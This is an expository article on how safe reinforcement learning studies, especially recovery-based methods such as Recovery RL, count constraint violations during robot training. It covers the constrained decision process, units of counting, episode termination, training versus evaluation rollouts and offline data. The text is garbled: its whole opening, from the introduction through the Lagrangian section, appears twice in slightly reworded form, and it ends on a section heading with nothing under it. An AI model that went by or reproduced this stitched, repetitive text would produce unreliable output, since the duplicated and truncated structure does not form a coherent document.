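# Measuring constraint violations during training in recovery-based safe reinforcement learning

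## Recovery methods and the violations they try to prevent

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Some of these trials can be dangerous. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a factory robot arm that starts out flailing at random while it learns to assemble parts, endangering anyone working near it. Safe reinforcement learning tries to limit such behaviour. Recovery-based methods, one family within it, give the agent a second controller used only to steer back to safety, and a learned predictor of danger that triggers the switch to that controller.

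The main claim for recovery methods is that the agent violates fewer safety constraints during training. Whether this holds for a given method depends on how researchers count violations, add them up and compare them with the reward, and these choices vary between studies.

### The constrained decision process

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that give the chance of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that assigns probabilities to the actions in each state, and learning means changing the policy. The constrained version adds a cost, a number (often 0 or 1) that the environment gives at each step to mark unsafe behaviour, and a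 cost limit $d$. Over an episode that runs from step 0 to step $T$, the problem is

$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma_c^t c_t\Big] \le d .$$

The discounts $\gamma$ and $\gamma_c$ lie between 0 and 1, and smaller values give later rewards and costs less weight. With both set to 1, $J_r$ is the expected return (the total task reward collected in an episode) and $J_c$ is the expected total cost. Ray, Achiam and Amodei use this undiscounted form in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* for Safety Gym, their suite of simulated robot tasks. A step there costs 1 if the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a hazard circle or knocking a fragile object, and 0 otherwise. A person chooses the limit $d$, and a limit of 10 permits an average of ten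 unsafe steps per episode.

### How Recovery RL acts

The standard example of a recovery method is the algorithm that *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) proposed for robots. It works in a constrained decision process where the cost is 1 if the current state is unsafe and 0 otherwise, and an episode ends at the first unsafe state. A constraint violation is therefore an entry into an unsafe state, which can happen at most once per episode.

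The algorithm trains a task policy that learns only to collect reward, a recovery policy that learns only to reduce risk, and a safety critic that estimates the chance of a future violation given a state and an action. Before the agent acts in the environment, the algorithm pretrains the critic and the recovery policy on offline data (previously collected transitions, some containing violations).

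1. The task policy proposes an action for the current state.
2. The safety critic scores the pair of state and proposed action.
3. If the score is at or below a risk threshold $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$, the agent executes the proposal. If the score is above it, the pair lies in the recovery zone, and the agent executes an action from the recovery policy instead.
4. The algorithm stores the outcome twice. The record for the critic and the recovery policy holds the action that the agent executed, with the cost. The record for the task policy holds the action that the task policy *proposed*, with the reward.
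5. All three components update on their own records.

The relabelling in step 4 lets the task policy learn from its own unsafe proposals. Suppose the task policy proposes driving into a wall and the recovery policy backs the robot away. If the stored record paired the backing-away action with its reward, the task policy would get no information about its own proposal and could keep making it indefinitely. With the relabelled record, it learns that proposing to drive into the wall results in moving backwards and making no progress. In effect, it learns in an altered environment where dangerous actions have harmless and unhelpful results. When Thananjeyan's group removed the relabelling, the agent rarely completed its task.

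The trick suits only off-policy learners, which can learn from stored transitions regardless of which policy produced them. On-policy learners assume that the current policy generated the data. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) argue in *SafeExplorer* that treating recovery steps as the task policy's own therefore biases every on-policy update. Their fix keeps the reward of the whole episode but leaves the recovery steps out of the sum used to update the task policy.

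The critic is the part on which everything else hangs. It learns to satisfy a Bellman equation, that is, an equation that defines the value of a state and action through the value of the next ones:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) \mid s_t, a_t\big].$$

If the current state is already unsafe, $c_t = 1$, the second term vanishes and the value is 1. Otherwise the value is the expected value at the next step, multiplied by the risk discount $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$. The equation comes from *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020), where $\pi$ is the agent's policy with its safety mechanism switched on. The critic is trained on the behaviour of that policy, as it is in Recovery RL. A critic trained on all of the agent's past behaviour, including its reckless early attempts, would overestimate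 risk, because even a cautious action looks dangerous if reckless ones tend to follow it.

With $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 1$, the critic's target is exactly the probability of a violation in the rest of the episode. With a smaller value, a violation that is certain to happen $k$ steps later scores only $\gamma_{\text{risk}}^k$. For their first navigation task, Thananjeyan's group used a discount of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.3. An unavoidable collision five steps ahead then scores about 0.33 and triggers recovery, while one six steps ahead scores 0.26 and does not. In their maze task, with a discount of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.15, the switch comes only two steps before the collision. The discount and threshold together determine how early the recovery policy takes over and how uncertain a violation must be for it not to, so a threshold of 0.3 does not mean that the agent tolerates a 30 percent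 chance of crashing. A higher discount gives earlier warning, but the group found that too high a value spread large risk estimates over so much of the state space that the critic no longer separated safe states from unsafe ones.

The recovery policy does not need to be able to do the task. In Recovery RL, it either directly outputs the action with the lowest estimated risk or uses a learned model of the environment to plan a few steps ahead and minimise the critic's risk estimate. *SEVI* (2026), a more recent method built from the same parts, trains its recovery policy on recoveries that human operators performed by remote control from states close to failure, including 200 on the physical robot. The policy learns local corrections that return the robot to a state where the task policy can resume.

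Violations can occur in a recovery-based system because the critic fails to detect danger, or because the critic detects it but the recovery policy fails to escape it. Both happened in the original experiments. In some tasks, the recovery policy was already active when most violations occurred, but in the obstacle-avoidance task on the physical robot, it was active for none of them.

### Training one policy on both aims

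Most competing methods train a single policy to learn both the task and the safety rule. The simplest is the reward penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount $\lambda$ from the reward whenever a violation occurs. OpenAI illustrates the problem with this penalty using a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable.

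A Lagrangian method adjusts the fine during training. It solves

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big),$$

so the multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the expected cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. The designer of the car picks an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm finds the fine that produces it.

Ray and colleagues have two objections to the fixed penalty. Nobody can work out in advance which $\lambda$ corresponds to a desired level of safety, and a penalty that produces a safe final policy does not ensure safety during training. The Lagrangian method addresses the first objection. I expect it to address the second only partly, because the multiplier starts to rise after the cost has exceeded the limit, and a low starting value lets the agent accumulate violations in the meantime. A pretrained safety critic, which the Lagrangian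 baselines in the Recovery RL experiments have, reduces this problem.

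## Recovery methods and the violations they try to prevent

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent learns by trial and error. It observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Some of these trials can be dangerous. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a factory robot arm that flails at random when it starts learning to assemble parts, endangering anyone working nearby. Safe reinforcement learning tries to keep such behaviour within bounds. Recovery-based methods, one family of safe reinforcement learning methods, add a second controller used only to steer the agent back to safety, and a learned predictor of danger that triggers the switch from the first controller to the second.

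The main claim for recovery methods is that the agent violates fewer safety constraints during training. Whether this holds for a given method depends on how researchers count the violations, add them up and compare them with the reward.

### The constrained decision process

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that give the chance of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that assigns probabilities to the actions in each state, and learning means changing the policy. The constrained version adds a cost, a number (often 0 or 1) that the environment gives at each step to mark unsafe behaviour, and a cost limit $d$. Over an episode that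 runs from step 0 to step $T$, the problem is

$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma_c^t c_t\Big] \le d .$$

The discounts $\gamma$ and $\gamma_c$ lie between 0 and 1 and reduce the weight of later rewards and costs. When both are 1, $J_r$ is the expected return (the total task reward collected in an episode) and $J_c$ is the expected total cost. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei use this undiscounted form for Safety Gym, their suite of simulated robot tasks. Each step has a cost of 1 if the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a hazard circle or knocking a fragile object, and 0 otherwise. A person chooses the limit $d$. For example, a limit of 10 permits an average of ten unsafe steps per episode.

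### How Recovery RL acts

The standard example of a recovery method is the algorithm that *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) proposes for robots. It works in a constrained decision process where the cost is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, and an episode ends at the first unsafe state. A constraint violation is therefore an entry into an unsafe state, which can happen at most once per episode.

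The algorithm trains a task policy that learns only to collect reward, a recovery policy that learns only to reduce risk, and a safety critic that estimates the chance of a future violation from a state and an action. Before online learning starts, it pretrains the critic and the recovery policy on offline data (transitions collected earlier, some of which contain violations).

1. The task policy proposes an action for the current state.
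2. The safety critic scores the pair of state and proposed action.
3. If the score is at or below a risk threshold $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$, the agent executes the proposal. If the score is above it, the pair lies in the recovery zone, and the agent executes an action from the recovery policy instead.
4. The algorithm stores the outcome twice. The record for the critic and the recovery policy holds the action that the agent executed, with the cost. The record for the task policy holds the action that the task policy *proposed*, with the reward.
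5. The algorithm updates the task policy, the recovery policy and the critic from these records.

The relabelling in step 4 records the action the task policy proposed, even when the recovery policy executed a different one, so that the task policy can learn from its own proposals. Suppose the task policy proposes driving into a wall and the recovery policy backs the robot away. If the record paired the backing-away action with its reward, the task policy would get no information about its proposal and could keep making it. From the relabelled record, it learns that proposing to drive into the wall results in moving backwards and making no progress. In effect, it learns in an altered environment where dangerous actions have harmless but unhelpful results. When Thananjeyan and colleagues removed the relabelling, the agent rarely completed its task.

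The trick suits only off-policy learners, which can learn from stored transitions regardless of which policy produced them. On-policy learners assume that the current policy generated the data. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) argue in *SafeExplorer* that, for these learners, treating recovery steps as if the task policy had taken them biases every update. They keep the reward of the whole episode but leave the recovery steps out of the sum that determines the task policy's update.

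Everything else hangs on the critic. It learns to satisfy a Bellman equation, that is, an equation that defines the value of a state and action through the value of the next ones:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) \mid s_t, a_t\big].$$

If the current state is unsafe, $c_t = 1$, the second term vanishes and the value is 1. Otherwise the value is the expected value at the next step, multiplied by the risk discount $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$. Recovery RL takes this kind of critic from *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020). A critic trained on the agent's whole history, including its reckless early behaviour, becomes too pessimistic, because it rates even a cautious action as dangerous if reckless ones tend to follow it. *Learning to be Safe* therefore trains the critic on the policy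 $\pi$ that the agent follows with its safety mechanism switched on, and Recovery RL does the same.

With $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 1$, the critic's target is exactly the probability of a violation in the rest of the episode. With a smaller value, a violation certain to occur $k$ steps later scores $\gamma_{\text{risk}}^k$. Thananjeyan and colleagues used a discount of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.3 for their first navigation task. An unavoidable collision five steps ahead scores about 0.33 and triggers recovery, but one six steps ahead scores 0.26 and does not. In their maze task, with a discount of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.15, recovery starts only two steps before an unavoidable collision. A threshold of 0.3 therefore does not mean that the agent tolerates a 30 percent chance of crashing. A higher discount gives earlier warning, but when it was too high, large risk estimates spread over so much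 of the state space that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart.

The recovery policy does not need to know how to do the task. In Recovery RL, it either directly outputs the action with the lowest estimated risk or plans ahead with a learned model of the environment to minimise the critic's risk estimate. *SEVI* (2026), a more recent method with the same parts, trains its recovery policy on recoveries that human operators steered by remote control near the edge of failure, including 200 on the physical robot. The policy makes a local correction that returns the robot to a state where the task policy can resume.

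Such a system can fail because the critic misses the danger or because the recovery policy can't escape a danger the critic has flagged. Both failures happened in the original experiments. In the maze, most violations happened while the recovery policy was active, but in obstacle avoidance on the physical robot, every violation happened while it was inactive.

### Training one policy on both aims

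Most competing methods train a single policy to learn both the task and the safety rule. The simplest, the reward penalty, subtracts a fixed amount $\lambda$ from the reward whenever a violation occurs. OpenAI illustrates the difficulty with a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable.

A Lagrangian method adjusts the fine during training. It solves

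$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big),$$

so the multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the expected cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. The designer of the car picks an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm looks for the fine that produces it.

Ray and colleagues object to the fixed penalty because nobody can work out in advance which $\lambda$ corresponds to a desired level of safety, and because a penalty that yields a safe final policy does not ensure safety during training. The Lagrangian method addresses the first objection but only partly addresses the second, since the multiplier starts to rise after the cost has exceeded the limit, and if its starting value is low, the agent can collect violations in the meantime. A pretrained safety critic reduces this problem, and the Lagrangian baseline in the Recovery RL experiments has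 one.

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) divides the field into methods that put safety into the learning objective and methods that override the agent's actions from outside. The method of Srinivasan and colleagues does not fit neatly into either group. It trains its policy with a Lagrangian penalty, but it also filters actions without a recovery policy, rejecting any that the critic scores as too risky and drawing again from the same policy until one passes.

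In Recovery RL, the task policy never receives the cost, so testing it with the overrides switched off would mean testing a different agent. The methods also differ in their goals. Daneshmand and colleagues point out that constrained optimisation trades cost against return, whereas their recovery method is designed to make falls as rare as possible. A Lagrangian agent that uses up its cost limit has done what its designer specified, but it will rank poorly in a table that orders methods by number of violations.

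### Safe while learning and safe afterwards

The constraint $J_c(\pi) \le d$ applies to a single policy, but training produces a long sequence of policies, $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots, \pi_N$, and the agent acts under each one. An algorithm can therefore satisfy the constraint at $\pi_N$ even if every earlier policy violated it.

Suppose two robots each spend 1,000 episodes learning to walk, and each falls once in the last 100. A test at the end gives both a fall rate of about 1 percent, even though the first robot fell 301 times over the whole of training and the second fell 13 times. In simulation, the extra falls only waste some computing time, because a reset undoes each one. In a laboratory, the first robot has probably needed several repairs, and somebody had to pick it up 301 times.

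The constrained decision process does not specify how to judge this history. Ray and colleagues make this point and recommend a measure that covers all of the agent's actual experience, rather than separate test episodes. Srinivasan and colleagues similarly state that their method aims to satisfy the constraint throughout training as well as at convergence.

Some algorithms are proven to meet this aim. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Wachi, Shen and Sui, records whether each algorithm has a theoretical guarantee of safety during training, after convergence, or both. About half of the algorithms in its table have a guarantee during training. Recovery RL has neither kind, and its paper lists formal guarantees as future work. Goodall and Belardinelli prove safety from the first step for a recovery method, assuming the algorithm knows the environment's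 transition probabilities exactly. A robot learning in an unfamiliar place does not know these probabilities. The case for Recovery RL as a safer way to learn therefore rests on experiments, and its strength depends on how reliably they count constraint violations.

### Limits on average cost and limits on any violation

Papers on safe reinforcement learning use the word "constraint" for two different requirements. One limits the expected cumulative cost of an episode, and the other limits the probability that an episode contains any violation at all:

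$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big] \le d \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{P}_\pi\big[\,c_t = 1 \text{ for some } t\,\big] \le \varepsilon .$$

To check a cost limit, a researcher averages the number of unsafe steps per episode. To check a probability limit, the researcher computes the fraction of episodes with at least one unsafe step, so an episode with 30 unsafe steps counts the same as an episode with one. A delivery robot that enters a forbidden area in one episode out of ten and stays there for 30 steps has an average cost of 3 and a violation probability of 0.1. A second robot that enters the area for a single step in every episode has an average cost of 1 and a violation probability of 1. Only the second robot meets a cost limit of 2, but only the first meets a probability limit of 0.2.

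Wachi and colleagues show that the probability of any violation is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps, so limiting the expected number also limits the probability. This helps only when the limit is small, since a cost limit of 1 or more allows a violation in every episode. Goodall and Belardinelli say that cost limits are often inappropriate for highly safety-critical uses because they hold only on average. Their method instead requires the probability of never violating the rule to stay above $1-\varepsilon$. In an episode of $T$ steps, it can allow a risk of $\varepsilon/T$ at each step, so that the total risk is at most $\varepsilon$.

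Recovery RL can be described as limiting either the probability of a violation or the expected number of visits to unsafe states. Thananjeyan and colleagues use the first description, and Wachi and colleagues use the second. The two quantities are equal when an episode ends at the first unsafe state, because the number of violations is then 0 or 1 and its average is the probability of a violation. This equality is exact only with a risk discount of 1. The published experiments used discounts between 0.5 and 0.85, which push the critic's value below the true probability. In Safety Gym, an episode continues after an unsafe step, so the same agent can look acceptable on one measure and unacceptable on the other.

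## Deciding which violations to count

A single training run can yield different violation totals, depending on what researchers count as one violation, whether the episode continues after it, whose behaviour they watch and when they start counting. Each choice can make a recovery method look better or worse.

### Steps, events and episodes

Researchers can count unsafe steps, events (unbroken runs of unsafe steps) or episodes. An episode counts as a violation if it contains an unsafe step or, in problems with a cost limit, if its total cost exceeds the limit.

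Which of two agents has more violations can depend on whether we count episodes, entries into the forbidden area, or time steps spent there. In an invented example, two cleaning robots must stay off a carpet, and each runs for 100 episodes. Robot A drives onto the carpet once in each of 20 episodes and stays for 10 steps each time. Robot B does so in only 10 episodes, but five times in each, for 2 steps at a time.

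| | Unsafe steps | Events | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 200 | 20 | 20 |
| Robot B | 100 | 50 | 10 |

Robot B looks safer by steps and by episodes, and robot A looks safer by events. The right unit depends on the harm. Steps matter if wet wheels soak the carpet for as long as they stand on it. Events matter if each crossing of the edge leaves a mark. Episodes matter if somebody has to clean up after any episode with a crossing, however many crossings it had.

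Published studies count violations in different units. Safety Gym counts steps. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) counts episodes, and a simulated running robot trained with its method exceeded the speed limit in fewer than 2 of 100 training episodes. *Assured RL* (2020) counts each time an agent in a maze hits a wall.

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object to plain step counts. They show two trajectories with similar total cost, one with a longest unsafe run of 8 steps and the other with a longest run of 3. They consider the long stay more harmful and also less useful for learning, since steps near the boundary teach the agent where the boundary is. Their alternative, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps, works as follows:

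1. For each episode, divide the longest run of unsafe steps by the length of the episode.
2. Take the largest of these fractions among the episodes collected between two policy updates.
3. Average the results over training, or separately over each third of training, so that a calm finish can't hide a reckless start.

Taking the largest value can give a higher violation score to methods that collect more episodes between updates, even if all methods behave identically. In Eckel and colleagues' small navigation tasks, the on-policy methods collected ten episodes at a time and the off-policy methods collected one. Suppose that, for every method, each episode has a one in ten chance of an unsafe run covering half its length, and otherwise has none. A method that collects single episodes scores 0.05 on average. A method that collects ten at a time averages about 0.33, because there is a 65 percent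 chance that a batch contains at least one unsafe run.

Event counts need a rule for when an event ends. If a robot leaves a forbidden carpet for one step and returns, a strict rule records two events and a lenient one records a single event. The strict rule records many events for a recovery method that keeps drifting over the boundary and backing out, but only one for an agent that enters the forbidden area and stays there.

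A recovery method designed for episodes that stop at the first violation may do badly on step counts in an environment where episodes continue, because step counts favor agents that leave unsafe states quickly. The critic in Recovery RL, for example, gives every unsafe state the value 1, whatever the agent does next. If the episode continued, a recovery policy that picks the action with the lowest estimated risk would not learn how to get out. The version that plans several steps ahead could still find a way out, since the states outside have lower values.

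What counts as a violation also depends on how researchers define "unsafe". In the tasks where Thananjeyan and colleagues have a robot lift a block from among others, a violation occurs when any object tilts by 15 degrees or more, so a 14-degree tilt doesn't count. On their physical robot, a neural network uses electric current readings and joint positions to classify whether the arm has hit something. Any collision it fails to detect is left out of the count for every method.

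### When a violation ends the episode

If an episode stops at its first violation, counting unsafe steps, violation events or violating episodes gives the same total. Every run of unsafe steps also has length 1, so the measure of consecutive unsafe steps loses its meaning and mostly reflects how short the violating episodes were.

Thananjeyan and colleagues justify ending an episode at a violation on the grounds that a real robot often has to halt because it has damaged itself or its surroundings. Benchmarks differ on this, as the section on test environments explains. Termination shortens episodes with violations, so the number of steps per episode differs between methods, and comparing total violations at equal episodes can rank methods differently from comparing them at equal steps.

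In an invented example, episodes last at most 100 steps. Method A crashes in 50 of every 100 episodes, always at step 90, while Method B crashes in 40 of every 100, always at step 10.

| | Crashes per 100 episodes | Steps taken in 100 episodes | Crashes per 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 50 | 9,500 | 526 |
| Method B | 40 | 6,400 | 625 |

Method B violates constraints less often per episode but more often per step. If a person sets up the robot at the start of every episode, it probably makes more sense to compare violations per episode. If the robot will work continuously, hours of operation matter more, so violations per step are the better measure.

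Termination also changes what the agents learn. A method that crashes early gets little experience from each episode, and Thananjeyan and colleagues remark that violations directly cut off further exploration. They plot their results against episodes, which favours the recovery method, because by episode 500 a baseline that crashes often has trained for fewer steps than a recovery agent that crashes less. Plotting against steps removes this disadvantage but gives the baseline more episodes in which to crash, so its total violations can exceed any number of episodes fixed in advance.

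The reward can also push agents towards or away from a violation that ends the episode. Standard simulated walking tasks include an "alive bonus", a constant reward for each step before the robot falls. Even an agent that ignores safety learns not to fall, because falling stops the bonus. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, removed the bonus from their tasks so that the reward would not implicitly include the safety rule. They tested an ordinary model-based method with and without the bonus.

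The Recovery RL experiments create the opposite incentive, which is to violate a constraint early. In the block-lifting tasks the reward is −1 per step until the robot lifts the block, and in the navigation tasks it is minus the distance to the goal. In the formal set-up, a violation moves the agent to a state where it receives zero reward from then on. If the code follows that set-up, an agent that has not yet learned to lift the block, with 30 steps left, can expect a return of −30 if it behaves safely and nearly 0 if it topples something at once. Nothing in the unconstrained baseline's objective counteracts this incentive. A reward penalty has to be large enough to outweigh it, and the best penalty found for the first block-lifting task was 50. Some of the unconstrained agent's violations may therefore come from the way the task ends, which makes a recovery method look better by comparison.

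Finally, the return is hard to interpret when episodes end early. Thananjeyan and colleagues left episodes with violations out of their reward curves, so those curves show how well each method did when it violated no constraints.

### Training rollouts and evaluation rollouts

A rollout is a recorded stretch of an agent's behaviour. In training rollouts the agent explores, usually by adding randomness to its actions. In evaluation rollouts a researcher typically freezes the policy and turns off the randomness. The two kinds of rollout can give very different violation counts for the same agent.

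The maze experiment in *Assured RL* isolates the effect of the randomness. It compares a standard Q-learning agent, which learns a value for each action in each state, with an agent that permanently discards any action it has found to be unsafe. Both learned to reach the goal at a similar pace. The second agent's wall collisions levelled off, but the standard agent kept hitting walls even after learning a value of minus infinity for doing so, because it still chose some actions at random. An evaluation without random actions would not have counted these collisions.

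Counts from training rollouts suit recovery methods, because the critic checks each action after it has been sampled. A Lagrangian agent without such a filter executes whatever it samples. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) go further in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, their successor to Recovery RL. Their recovery policy executes the mean of its action distribution instead of a random draw, so exploration noise stops when that policy takes over. Counts from evaluation rollouts are more favourable to methods that explore recklessly but end up with a safe policy.

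Zhang and colleagues report both the number of violations during training and the violation rate over 500 test episodes. They count 0 training violations for a purely offline method, which learns from stored data and never acts in the environment while learning. This count is correct, but it gives no information about the policy, whose safety can be judged only from the test episodes.

The return can also differ between evaluation and training rollouts. Luo and Ma (2021) reran Recovery RL on four small balancing tasks in *Learning Barrier Certificates*. In Swing, where a cart must swing a pole widely without dropping it, the learned policy did not reach a reasonably high reward in evaluation. During training, however, the agent was reaching high-reward regions while exploring after about 400 episodes, with few violations from then on.

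*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure between the two. Its method falls back on a conservative policy when the predicted cost of an episode gets too high. The paper estimates the current policy's cost from a batch of 128 trajectories and reports the largest estimate from the whole of online learning. The maximum suits the paper's aim of keeping every policy in training below the cost limit, but it does not distinguish one bad policy from fifty. Averaging over the batch can also hide rare disasters, since one trajectory with a cost of 640 among 127 clean ones gives an average of only 5. The paper evaluates the agent with its fallback active, which is the right test for any method with overrides.

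### Random steps, interventions and resets

Many off-policy methods begin by taking random actions to fill their memory with varied data. Eckel and colleagues give their off-policy methods 5,000 random steps out of 1 million in the small tasks and 50,000 out of 10 million in the larger ones. Both are half a percent of training, but a random agent may violate constraints far more often than a trained one. If it did so once every 20 steps, the 5,000 steps would add 250 violations, which could be more than a careful method commits in the rest of training.

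Leaving out the random steps favors the methods that use them. Starting the count later for every method puts recovery methods at a disadvantage, because a pretrained critic probably prevents the most harm early in training, when the task policy's proposals are close to random. An algorithm's episode numbering can also affect which steps are counted. Thomas and colleagues' algorithm collects initial data with a random policy before its first numbered episode, so a count that starts at episode 1 would exclude any violations during that collection.

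Human interventions on physical robots raise a similar difficulty. If an operator catches a robot just before it falls, the log shows no violation, although the robot did nothing to avoid one. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the critic could call a human supervisor where a recovery policy is hard to learn. Such a system might have very few violations but a great many calls, and its record would look excellent unless it included the calls. Manual resets should also be recorded, because a robot stuck in a corner may have broken no rule but still needed someone to move it. Interventions need a separate total, since many of them prevent nothing serious and counting them as violations would be too harsh.

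### Violations in the offline data

Recovery methods do much of their learning about danger from offline data, before online learning begins. The usual plot shows cumulative violations from that point on, so it leaves out the violations in the offline data.

Thananjeyan and colleagues collected such data on purpose. For the navigation tasks and the physical robot, they placed the agent at various starting points and drove it into the nearest obstacle. For the block-lifting tasks, a simple controller guided the gripper towards the objects and added random noise once it was close, to make toppling more likely. They state how many of the recorded transitions contain a violating state:

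| Task | Offline transitions | With a violating state | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 | 5.7% |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 | 9.7% |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 11.6% |
| Object Extraction | 20,000 | 363 | 1.8% |
| Object Extraction with a dynamic obstacle | 20,000 | 896 | 4.5% |
| Image Maze | 20,000 | 3,466 | 17.3% |
| Obstacle avoidance on the physical robot | 6,000 | 649 | 10.8% |

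Their plots show only the violations that occurred during online training. All methods with a safety critic, including the Lagrangian baselines, received the same offline data, so comparisons among them are fair in that respect. The unconstrained agent and the reward penalty, which the group included for its "surprising efficacy and simplicity", used no offline data.

The group also tested how much the offline data contribute on Object Extraction, the task of lifting one block without toppling the others. Recovery RL performed much worse without pretraining. Performance fell far less when they kept the pretraining but stopped updating the critic and the recovery policy online, so on this task the method learned about danger mostly from the offline data. When they shrank the offline set from 20,000 transitions, performance stayed good down to 1,000 and deteriorated significantly below that.

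Counting offline violations can change how methods compare, as an invented example shows. Suppose a recovery method has 50 online violations on Object Extraction and a baseline has 300, or 6 times as many. If the baseline uses the same offline data, the 363 offline violations are added to both, so the totals become 413 and 663 and the factor drops to 1.6. If the baseline is instead a reward penalty, which needs no offline data, its total stays at 300, and the recovery method has more violations, with 413.

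The example counts each violating state as a separate violation, which is probably too harsh. If the recording continues after a block has toppled, one accident can produce several transitions with violating states, so the 363 transitions are an upper limit on the number of accidents. If each toppling had produced three such transitions, there would have been 121 topplings, and the recovery method's total would be 171, against 300 for the reward penalty. The result depends on how many separate times something fell over, which the published figures don't include.

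The results with the smaller offline set favor the recovery method more. A set of 1,000 transitions with the same share of violating states would contain about 18 of them. If the online count stayed at 50, the total would be about 68, still well below 300. A researcher who wants to claim fewer violations overall has good reason to run the main comparison with the smallest offline set that works.

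Thananjeyan and colleagues respond to this criticism by arguing that offline violations can happen under human supervision or under simple hand-designed policies, so the robot sees examples of failure without having too many uncontrolled ones while it learns. They add that the data can come from other tasks the robot has already performed in the same environment.

The reply holds when supervision makes a violation less harmful. A person can drive a robot arm slowly into a plastic obstacle and stop at first contact, whereas an exploring agent may hit it at full speed. The reply also holds when the data already exist or serve many tasks, because the extra harm per task is then small, and when the violations happen in a simulator. For example, Wendl and colleagues train the starting policy for their real race car in simulation, where hitting a tyre does no damage.

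It fails when the harm is much the same whoever is in control. Nobody would deliberately crash a car carrying passengers, or overdose patients, to provide examples for a critic. It is also weaker when the offline violations come from an agent acting at random, as in half of the data Luo and Ma gave to Recovery RL. Gentle, supervised failures may be safer but less useful, since they may not resemble the fast failures that the critic will later have to predict.

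The numbers in the invented example show how much the reply has to deliver. If one supervised violation does a fraction $w$ of the harm of an uncontrolled one, the recovery method does less total harm than the reward penalty when

$$50 + 363\,w < 300,$$

that is, when $w$ is below about 0.69. For a slow touch against a plastic obstacle this seems easy to satisfy. With a toppled stack of glassware, the supervised version breaks as many glasses as the other one, and $w$ is 1.

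Other safe learning methods also have uncounted violations. Luo and Ma report zero violations during training for their own method, which starts from a policy that is already safe. They obtained that policy by running an ordinary learner for 100,000 steps, checking it every 10,000 and keeping the first safe version. They do not count any violations from that run. Their Recovery RL runs started from 40,000 offline steps that, in their words, "are free and are not counted". On three of the four tasks, Recovery RL had a similar number of unsafe episodes to the ordinary learner, and on Swing it had the most of the methods they single out. Counting its offline violations could only make its results worse, although the ordinary learner had also started from the safe policy, which was obtained without counting violations.

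*MESA* (2021), a follow-up to Recovery RL, shows why a single total for offline violations may not be enough. It trains a safety critic on data from a range of environments, adapts the critic and the recovery policy on a small dataset from the new environment, and then runs Recovery RL there. Violations in the earlier environments may be treated as already incurred and shared across many later uses. Those in the small dataset happened in the environment where the method is meant to prevent violations, so they belong in its total for that environment.

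### What a paper should state about its count

A reader can recompute a total under different choices only if the paper reports the ingredients:

- The condition that makes a state unsafe, including any threshold, and the sensor or classifier that detects it.
- The unit. If it is the event, also the rule for when one event ends and the next begins.
- Whether a violation ends the episode, and how many episodes and how many steps each method took.
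- Whether the count comes from training or evaluation rollouts, with how much randomness, and with the recovery policy switched on or off.
- The step at which the count starts, the violations during any random warm-up, and separate totals for human interventions and manual resets.
- The number of separate offline violations as well as the number of violating transitions, how they happened, and which methods used the data.
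- Any earlier run that produced a starting policy, along with the violations spent on hyperparameter search, which a later section takes up.

Papers should report online and offline violations separately, because a reader who thinks supervised accidents are harmless will want only the online count, while one working with glassware will want the total.

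## Summing violations over training

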